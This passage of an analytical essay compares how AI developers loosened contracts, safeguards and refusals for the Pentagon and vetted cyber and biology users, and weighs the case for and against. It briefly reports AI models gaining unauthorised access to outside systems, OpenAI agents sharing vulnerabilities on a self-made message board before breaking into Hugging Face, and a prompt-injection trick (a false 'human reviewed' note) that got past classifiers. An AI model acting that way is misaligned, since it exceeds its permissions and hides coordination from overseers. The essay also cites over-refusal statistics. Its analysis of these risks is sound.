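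The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These agencies include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications on the largest scale. OpenAI reported the assurance separately from the contract language it quoted, so it is unclear whether the contract contains it. The assurance also does not exclude all intelligence work, since the February contract has a clause governing "intelligence activities" and military headquarters have their own intelligence staff.

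### OpenAI's charge against other developers

OpenAI defended the deal by saying that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not name the labs there, but it also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, "including Anthropic's". Until that month, Claude had been the only such model on the military's classified systems.

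The charge is partly right about Anthropic. Claude Gov does refuse less, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy on a classified network. But "removed" is too strong, because Anthropic says the model is only less likely to refuse. If Albergotti's report is correct, the first half of the charge fits Google and xAI. The second half hardly does, since both had accepted a clause that left them few usage rules to rely on.

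OpenAI was a competitor under heavy criticism when it said this, and it was comparing its plans with other companies' existing services. Its arrangement offers more protection than Anthropic's only if its classifiers and staff can monitor activity on a classified network.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon wanted changes to the model as well as the contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same label.

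An OpenAI spokesperson said that the released document was a draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer while the Pentagon investigated. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

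I would not conclude from this that OpenAI agreed to the clause.

The papers could reflect either a signed clause or a clerical mix-up over drafts. But OpenAI's denial confirms that the Pentagon proposed the language. The Pentagon presumably wanted it because permission in a contract is of little use to an officer if the model keeps refusing the work.

### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's general policy has since become more explicit about exceptions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans developing, procuring or using weapons. It also bans any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. OpenAI may then grant a named partner an exception for a particular use, under particular conditions. OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic in requiring approval for a whole field.

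The policy refers to a separate set of principles for judging such requests, in which OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations or targeting, although systems that automate much of the targeting process get "heightened scrutiny".

The principles also soften the red line on autonomous weapons. In February OpenAI had ruled out any use of its technology to direct them. Under the principles, human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". A commander could apparently set the type of target, the area and the time limit, then let the system act within those limits. The cloud-only term in the Pentagon contract may still prevent this for now, but OpenAI no longer treats such use as wrong in every case. In June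 2025 one of its officials was still citing a ban on weapons work as a limit on the Pentagon pilot.

### Google's classified agreement

Google gave up a similar ban in stages. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition, it let a contract lapse for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. It then pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but withdrew the pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

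In late April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to put Gemini on classified networks. The text is not public, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* says the full details are classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which other outlets have repeated. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who separately confirmed the "all lawful use" standard.

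The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. According to the wording reproduced by CGTN (2026), the parties agree that Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either without "appropriate" human oversight and control. Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

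The sentence on surveillance and weapons is broad because it expressly counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons. But "should not" is weak language for a contract, and experts told Nolan it places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. "Appropriate" oversight is also open to interpretation. If Google thought a use violated these terms but the Pentagon considered it lawful, the no-veto clause suggests that the Pentagon's view would prevail.

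Google's duty to adjust safeguards is the biggest difference between its deal and OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, read it to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. "Settings and filters" most naturally refers to software around Gemini, so Google may not have to retrain the model to refuse less. Bullock also cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances. Google's deal appears more permissive, but this comparison relies on a leaked summary of Google's deal and excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish.

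Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In February it also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware, it withdrew after an ethics review. Google could choose not to build a weapons product, but the April terms give it much less say over how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

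### The protest by Google's employees

More than 600 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to reject the classified deal, arguing that this was the only way to make sure nobody misused Google's AI. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, later told Nolan that about a thousand people had signed. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the terms, then publicly called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

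Google stood by the agreement and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The unnamed researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the agreement because management had never clearly announced it. A former employee who had resigned over Maven thought staff had lost much of their influence since 2018, partly because of layoffs and partly because Google had closed many of the internal forums where people used to organise. Google also had a commercial argument it had lacked in 2018, since its competitors had accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing.

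### xAI, Meta and Microsoft

xAI seems to have agreed most readily. It signed a deal for Grok on classified systems in February 2026, on the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). It had reportedly told the Pentagon beforehand that it accepted the standard at any level of classification. No red lines of its own have come to light, and it did not answer Axios's questions. Unlike Google, it was still bidding in the Pentagon's drone contest that month. OpenAI had a limited part in a bid, to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones or select targets.

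Meta's arrangement differs because anyone can download Llama's parameters and run the model without Meta's help. In November 2024 Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its usage policy otherwise barred military work. The announcement changed only who had permission, but an agency with its own copy can retrain the model to refuse less and choose which classifiers to run, if any.

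Microsoft mainly supplies infrastructure here, although its Azure terms gave the Pentagon access to OpenAI's models in 2023. When Microsoft signed its own classified agreement in May 2026, Michael described it and Amazon as "infrastructure companies", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

### The agreements of May 2026

That agreement was one of eight that the Pentagon announced on 1 May. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Meta or Anthropic. It permits "lawful operational use" on networks for Secret and more highly classified information. The deals were less complete than the announcement suggested. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising details.

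Of the eight, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA provide models, while Amazon and Microsoft provide infrastructure, according to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026). Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released a model when it got its agreement. Michael said the group included open-source providers, which was new for the Pentagon. A developer that hands over an open model, such as Llama, has little technical control over what the model refuses afterwards.

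Outsiders cannot tell whether the eight companies accepted the same terms. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon to provide the full contracts, identify any differences between them, and explain whether it had offered other companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She complained that the department had disclosed nothing about their substance beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

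These terms now cover far more of the military's work than they did in the spring. Michael said about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September, and the rest was due to follow by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move included all of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-run successor to the project that Google left. Michael said the system's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. OpenAI's red lines do not prevent ChatGPT's use in Maven, because helping a person analyse a battlefield is different from directing an autonomous weapon.

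### Other governments

Meta has also opened Llama to allied governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan. It loosened its rules for them but did not provide a model with fewer refusals. OpenAI expects to work on national security with US allies that meet its standards on democratic governance and human rights, but its principles don't mention any ally that has a custom model or an exception. The Google and xAI terms described here concern only the Pentagon. Allied agencies may have private arrangements, as American agencies did before Anthropic announced Claude Gov.

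The table compares the developers by layer. Much of it rests on their own statements or on press reports.

| Developer | Contract | Technical safeguards | The model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Pentagon terms of January 2026 | Many restrictions lifted, but bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans kept | A limited monitor that cannot block requests and whose scores Anthropic cannot read | Fewer than in the commercial model |
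| OpenAI, unclassified platform | All lawful uses | Reports conflict | Reports conflict |
| OpenAI, classified networks | All lawful purposes, with limits on weapons and automated decisions tied to existing rules, and a ban on intentional domestic surveillance | Under OpenAI's control, by its own account | No "guardrails off" model, by its own account; the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" |
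| Google, classified networks | Any lawful government purpose, with "should not" wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Adjustable at the government's request, reportedly | Not public; some restrictions reportedly removed on the unclassified platform |
| xAI | All lawful use, with no known exceptions | Not public | Not public for classified networks; some restrictions reportedly removed on the unclassified platform |
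| Meta | Defence use allowed, despite a general ban | Up to whoever runs the model | Same as the public model, unless the user retrains it |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, NVIDIA and Reflection, May 2026 | Lawful operational use; full terms not public | Not public | Not public |

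## The case that vetted users need different limits

Anthropic and OpenAI defend looser limits for some customers by arguing that the danger in a request depends partly on who makes it. A developer writes its general limits for strangers whose intentions it doesn't know, some of whom mean harm. An intelligence agency, by contrast, has legal authority for its work and has trained and vetted its staff, and lawyers, inspectors and Congress oversee what they do. A refusal can also do more harm to an agency than to a curious member of the public, because if a model won't explain an intercepted message about a planned attack, the agency may miss a warning. Limits strict enough for the general public will therefore obstruct agencies' work to protect it.

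In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI applies this reasoning to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The company argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user can be trusted, and the level of access.

Anthropic reasons about governments in a similar way. Its usage policy describes the rules as an attempt at the best balance between beneficial uses and potential harms, and the next sentence allows exceptions for government customers. Read together, the two sentences imply that an exception comes from weighing benefits and harms again for a customer whose mission and legal powers Anthropic knows.

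### The CDC's refused prompts

The best-documented case of refusals obstructing a US agency occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the CDC. Anthropic and its partners then made the model usable for the agency's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not describe the refused prompts in its order, but an agency that studies outbreaks has to ask how pathogens spread and kill, and developers make their models cautious about those questions.

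The incident supports the case for tailoring limits to vetted users. The CDC was a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose that the public limits did not suit, and Anthropic could adapt the agency's access without loosening the limits for the public. Anthropic still described the problem as only "almost resolved" in correspondence with the Pentagon that began in December 2025.

However, the incident is weak evidence that refusals do agencies serious harm. The government's lawyers raised it repeatedly in their briefs, but the district court found nothing to suggest that the CDC was dissatisfied with how Anthropic had resolved it or thought the company had even been negligent. The order mentions no delayed investigation and no harm to anyone's health. The incident also involved a civilian agency whose work few people consider dangerous, so it is a poor guide to what a model should do for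 a unit that hacks foreign computers.

Better safeguards for everyone can fix some over-refusal without special access. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, an announcement of its most capable public model at the time, reports that the latest biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than those launched with the previous version. Fable still passed questions about life-sciences research and development to Anthropic's Opus models, so a specialist at the CDC might have needed special access.

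### A rule for when to refuse

Neither company publishes a formula, but the reasoning amounts to a rule. A model should refuse a request when:

chance of harm × size of harm > chance of benefit × size of benefit

The left side is the expected harm from answering, and the right side is the expected harm from refusing. Both should include only the difference the model makes. If an analyst could do the same task by hand in an hour, the harm from refusing is the loss of that hour.

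The model usually can't tell who is asking, so the developer has to estimate these numbers for everyone who might send the same request. Vetting changes who is in that group, which can change the right response to the request.

One example is a request to summarise a batch of intercepted messages and name the people in them. The numbers below are invented for illustration and measure harm and benefit in the same arbitrary units.

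| Who is asking | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Chance of benefit | Size of benefit | Expected benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 5% | 100 | 5 | 20% | 5 | 1 | Refuse |
| Cleared analysts | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 40 | 20 | Answer |

The harm is ten times larger in the analysts' row because an agency can raid a house because of a wrong name. The model should still answer the analysts, since harm is fifty times less likely and the benefit is much greater. Refusing them would be the better choice only if the chance of harm rose above 2%.

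The argument depends on the estimates, which developers don't publish. The chance of harm is the hardest to estimate because serious abuses are rare and agencies tend to keep them secret. A developer that hopes to win a contract also has a reason to underestimate it.

Some people would reject the rule itself for certain uses, because it allows a large enough benefit to justify anything. Anthropic seems to have kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans both because of the chance and size of the harm and on principle. It argued that Claude was not safe for either use, but it also told the district court that giving up such limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that would stand even if the expected benefits outweighed the harms.

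### Vetted access in cybersecurity

Developers apply the same principle to hospitals, banks and security firms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

One way to get Mythos is through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the conditions for each.

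| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations, with no default limit on users | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, multi-factor login |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of the team's skill, background checks, stronger login security, devices the organisation controls |
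| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Similar security checks, managed devices, and an in-depth review with the US government |

Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, can apply too. They must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. No tier permits extortion, election interference or physical damage, and the general usage policy still applies in full. The programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so a member who asks a dangerous biology question faces the same restrictions as anyone else.

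OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work, and offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit access where it could not see how people used the model. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

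OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) provides the best measurements of what tailoring a model changes. It announced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards around OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both on requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. Sol fulfilled 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and only 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled 95.0%.

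Training alone was therefore enough to produce nearly all of Sol's refusals. Sol would still have refused a vetted defender 98 times in 100, even with a permissive contract and no classifiers. This is good evidence that a developer sometimes has to change the model itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. It is weaker evidence about how often over-refusal happens, because OpenAI chose requests from the risky end of security work and measured only whether the model complied. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been encountering high refusal rates across the leading models.

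OpenAI verifies the identities of members in both Daybreak tiers, monitors their use, restricts them to approved purposes and requires them to make legal attestations. Since September 2026, it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

### Life sciences and government testers

Biology has similar programmes, though their conditions are less public. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to research and development, and leaves the model's other safeguards in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. It acknowledges that its standard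 safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

The idea of giving vetted users different limits is older than these programmes. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it let some users receive answers without its classifiers' restrictions. Its staff first checked by hand that each user's organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and kept information secure.

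Government testers have had the fewest limits. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI systems. Anthropic gave them models ranging from "completely unprotected" to fully safeguarded and explained how the safeguards worked. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. One attack evaded detection so thoroughly that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw.

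This example is hard to object to, since the testers needed an unguarded model to make the guarded one safer. But they were looking for faults to report to Anthropic, while an intelligence analyst has a different purpose and does not have to report anything to the developer.

The US government has also relied on this principle when deciding what a company may release. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders while a government order still restricted Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Vetted users therefore regained the version with looser safeguards before the public regained Fable 5, which has tighter ones. The White House had cleared both by 1 July (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

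Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified security teams in the US public sector can use Mythos in Amazon's government cloud. They use it for cyber defence, a much narrower range of work than the Pentagon's terms for Claude Gov allowed.

The civilian programmes support tailoring limits to vetted users, but they don't fully justify the government versions. Anthropic's cyber programme loosens safeguards only for cybersecurity and doesn't change the usage policy, whereas the Pentagon received looser contract terms and a model that refuses less across military work. The programme also normally requires members to let Anthropic retain their data and review automated warnings. Because Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support that review, Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers it has exempted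 from data retention. By default, though, Anthropic monitors users more closely when its models refuse less, and it can't do that on a classified network.

### Misuse by outsiders

Vetting works best against strangers who want to misuse a model. A criminal could open an ordinary account in minutes, but would have to forge an organisation's history to join a red-team programme, or get a job and a clearance to use Claude Gov. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials make it harder to steal an approved user's access, and a classified network's separation from the internet makes it harder still.

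However, outsiders can also attack through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a document or web page and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Intelligence analysts are unusually exposed because they read so much material written by adversaries. Anthropic patched one such weakness after government testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the content could get past its early classifiers. A background check on the analyst would not have prevented this kind of attack, because the attacker is someone else.

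### Misuse by the agency or its staff

A background check can exclude some people who would abuse their access, and the threat of losing a clearance or a career deters others. But an analyst may pass the check and start abusing their access years later, or misuse the model in a way that looks like ordinary work.

Vetting offers even less protection when the agency's leaders order the misuse. A developer can check that a security firm exists, has real clients and has permission to test their systems. But an intelligence agency certifies its own users and declares its own work lawful, even when it might be breaking the law. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic, but nothing public shows that Anthropic vets individual users of Claude Gov.

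A powerful institution can also do far more harm than a stranger. A stalker with a capable model can make one person's life miserable, but an agency may hold records on millions of people, have the power to detain them, and be able to classify the evidence of its actions. Suppose the analysts' request in the invented example could serve a programme of unlawful mass surveillance, with a possible harm of 100,000 units. The model should then refuse if the chance of that harm is greater than one in 5,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of official abuse that precisely. A supporter and a critic of tailoring could agree on the rule and every other number, yet reach opposite answers because one trusts the government slightly more.

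Anthropic has treated a connection to the security services as a reason for caution. In an October 2026 version of its cyber programme page, it wrote that the risk of others passing on or repurposing its capabilities is higher when an organisation "primarily serves military, intelligence, or law enforcement customers", and that it took "a more cautious approach" to such organisations. The passage seems to be aimed at contractors, and the current version of the page omits it. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a government mission makes a customer safer.

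### Honest mistakes

A wrong answer can mislead a well-meaning analyst just as it can mislead a member of the public. Training helps, because an experienced analyst is more likely to notice that a summary has missed a joke or confused two cousins. But analysts also work under time pressure, and an error has greater consequences when an agency acts on it.

Anthropic recognises that trust in the user doesn't solve this problem. It requires a qualified person to review the model's high-risk recommendations in fields such as medicine and law, whoever the customer is. Its case to the Pentagon was based on the same concern. Dario Amodei wrote that the proposed guardrails came from "how these particular models behave", not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. According to the district court, one of Anthropic's concerns was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its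 user intended.

Ordinary refusals don't prevent many honest mistakes, because the model may answer a harmless-looking question badly. Relaxing refusals doesn't necessarily make any single answer less accurate, but it lets people use the model for more tasks where a mistake could be serious.

### Misbehaviour by the model

A model may also do harm that its user never asked for. When OpenAI opened Daybreak, it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developer and user intended, and vetting the user doesn't make that less likely.

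In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees told a conference in August that before the break-in, the agents had created a message board and used it to share the vulnerabilities they had found. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less, was not involved, so the episode is not evidence that such training makes a model more dangerous in this way.

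A model's own behaviour matters for the permissions that agencies have obtained. An agency that uses a model for offensive cyber operations gives it tools for breaking into computers, and would want it to stay reluctant to attack systems without authorisation as much as it would want almost any other trait. Careful users can reduce the danger through supervision. OpenAI advises Daybreak members to run the model in an isolated environment, specify which systems it may touch, and have its riskier actions reviewed before they take effect. A background check doesn't establish that users will take these precautions.

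### The defenders' reply

Defenders of tailoring can reply that refusals were never meant to control governments. Agencies already have wiretaps and weapons, which can do more damage than a chatbot's answers, and democracies control their use through law. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can investigate abuses. Courts can stop unlawful programmes and punish the people responsible, and Congress can cut off funding. A model is badly placed to do any of this because it receives the text of a request but not the warrant behind it. It may obstruct a lawful investigation and assist an unlawful one that somebody has described politely.

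Anthropic accepted much of this in its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The company relied on its two red lines in the contract for uses where it thought the law or the technology was not ready.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants Claude Gov to treat every analyst as a possible stalker, but it is less convincing on the worst institutional abuses. Inspectors general and courts mostly act afterwards, and they need evidence. People who don't know that an agency has analysed their messages can hardly sue over it. The law may also permit what worries the critics, such as combining purchased records into profiles of millions of Americans, in which case an inspector would have no violation to report.

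The red lines are meant to fill that gap, but they vary by vendor. Google's agreement reportedly uses only the weaker "should not" wording, and the Pentagon has moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other developers.

Legal oversight also depends on people inside the agency who notice something wrong and report it. An unlawful surveillance programme used to need many analysts to read the messages, and any of them might have objected. If a model reads the messages instead, far fewer people need to know about the programme, and a model that refuses less is less likely to act as a check in their place.

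## The case that these versions lower assurance

Safety engineers want evidence that a model is safe for the particular job it will do. When a developer relaxes a limit, the model can take on a new job, and engineers would not assume that evidence from the old job still applies. This objection to the government versions would stand even if every analyst were honest and every agency obeyed the law.

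Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, have made this argument at the greatest length. Khlaaf is a safety engineer who used to work at OpenAI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) accuses AI developers of replacing the methods that engineers use for reactors and weapons with weaker ones that go by the same names. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) had already questioned whether armed forces should build on commercial models at all.

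Neither paper mentions Claude Gov, which was not yet public, or Anthropic's usage-policy exceptions. They discuss military use of commercial models in general, and their examples include OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Applying their argument to models that refuse less is therefore an inference, though a fairly direct one.

### Acceptance for a stated use

In engineering, safety means that a system doesn't harm people, their surroundings or important assets. The risk can't be reduced to zero, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. Khlaaf and West take their account of that decision from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should impose at most 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought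 that in a democracy, engineers should only estimate the risk, and society should decide whether to accept it.

Engineers then have to show that the system stays within the limit, often with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined operating environment. They work out what could go wrong and why, then use analysis and testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

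The testing includes verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job in the real setting without unacceptable risk. A model that names the people in intercepted messages might pass verification by always giving a name and a confidence score, but fail validation because the names are wrong when the speakers use slang. Khlaaf and West describe a similar real case, in which the Israeli military used commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza despite evidence that such models were poor at Arabic.

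Errors also build up when one step feeds the next. If a model transcribes, translates, identifies and summarises, and gets each step right 95% of the time, only about 81% of the results will be right throughout. (The 95% is invented, and the sum assumes that the errors are unrelated.)

A safety case covers one application, so a new application needs a new argument. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular design against the requirements for its intended use, and they have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. An aircraft approved for short flights over land would need more evidence before it carried passengers across an ocean, even if the aircraft itself were unchanged.

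Anthropic's June 2024 exception for foreign intelligence analysis and its later permissions for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection were changes of use in this sense. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the military has since gone further, with US Central Command using Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Evidence that a model summarises messages well enough to warn a diplomat would do little to show that it can rank targets for bombing.

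Higher stakes also require more evidence. Engineers grade some safeguards by Safety Integrity Level, which limits how often one may fail when needed.

| Safety Integrity Level | Permitted rate of failure when needed | Tests without a failure needed to show that a safeguard reaches the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
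| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

The number of tests needed can be calculated from the failure rates that Khlaaf and West give. A safeguard that fails with probability *p* will pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The same calculation applies to a model's mistakes. It holds only if the tests resemble real use, and it does not hold against an adversary who chooses words to fool the model.

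### Safety co-option

Khlaaf and West argue that developers have co-opted the vocabulary of this practice and left out much of its content. They also call this "safety revisionism" and trace it through several terms.

AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model pursues what people intend, or that it can't help someone build a biological weapon. A model could meet both definitions and still attribute a message to the wrong person. Developers have also changed the meaning of "safety case". Engineers use one to show that a system meets a target set beforehand, whereas Google DeepMind's safety framework describes it as a basis for setting the target. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging an attack to test whether an organisation could detect and respond to a real one. At AI companies, it usually means probing a model for harmful answers and then training it not to give them.

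Because the meanings have changed, an official who approves military systems may see the familiar words and assume that the usual evidence exists. The changes also make developers responsible for both estimating the risk and deciding how much of it the public should bear, two jobs that Starr wanted to keep separate.

Anthropic's first exceptions fit this pattern, although Khlaaf and West don't discuss them. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* called the exceptions "carefully calibrated" and limited them to models that ranked low on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. In effect, Anthropic used a threshold for one hazard as a condition for a use that carried a different one. A low rank suggests that a model would be little help to a terrorist, but it isn't evidence that the model reads intercepted Pashto correctly.

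"Co-option" also implies that developers took the words knowingly, and there is little evidence that they did. Safety engineers had rarely faced a product with no single intended use, and developers may have borrowed the nearest terms. Some of the risks that Khlaaf and West dismissed as speculative have also become more real. They objected in 2025 to the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to AI models, and in July 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got into outside computer systems without authorisation. Khlaaf has replied that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped OpenAI's agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data, according to a press summary by the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf may be right, but is still accepting that there was something to stop. The complaint about vocabulary still holds, because an official can misread a borrowed term whatever the developer's motive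 was.

### How the developers' frameworks scored

Developers set their own thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%, so some of the shortfall was avoidable.

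The scores for risk tolerance bear most directly on the co-option charge. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders can't check whether a system meets a limit the company hasn't stated. Independent checks inside the companies were also scarce, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

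These percentages measure companies' written commitments, not how safe their models are, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores "may be natural" in a field much younger than the industries they used as a benchmark. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model is accurate enough for intelligence work.

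Anthropic, the top scorer, has since loosened its framework. The version it adopted in February 2026 emphasises voluntary restraint over hard commitments, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. The change came in the same week that Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum over its limits on military use, though CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear whether the two were connected. Anthropic said that it had meant the old policy to build an industry consensus, which had not happened, and that the policy was out of step with the political climate in Washington. Whatever the reason for the change, a threshold gives others only weak assurance if the company can revise it by itself.

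### Removing one safeguard and weakening another

A made-up example shows how much protection can be lost when a developer loosens more than one safeguard. Suppose a model has three independent safeguards against harmful requests: its training, a classifier that can block, and a person who reviews how staff use the model. If each misses one harmful request in ten, all three will miss the same request only once in a thousand (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10).

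A government version might run on a classified network where no classifier can block anything, and it might be retrained to refuse only half of harmful requests.

| Arrangement | Missed by training | Missed by classifier | Missed by reviewer | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Classifier removed | 1 in 10 | None in place | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
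| Classifier removed, training weakened | 1 in 2 | None in place | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |

Together, the two changes let fifty times as many harmful requests through, though neither looks drastic alone. By the failure rates that Khlaaf and West list, the protection drops from the edge of Level 3 to Level 1. Vetting can make up for this if it makes harmful requests fifty times rarer. If each harm is also ten times larger at an agency, the requests would have to be five hundred times rarer.

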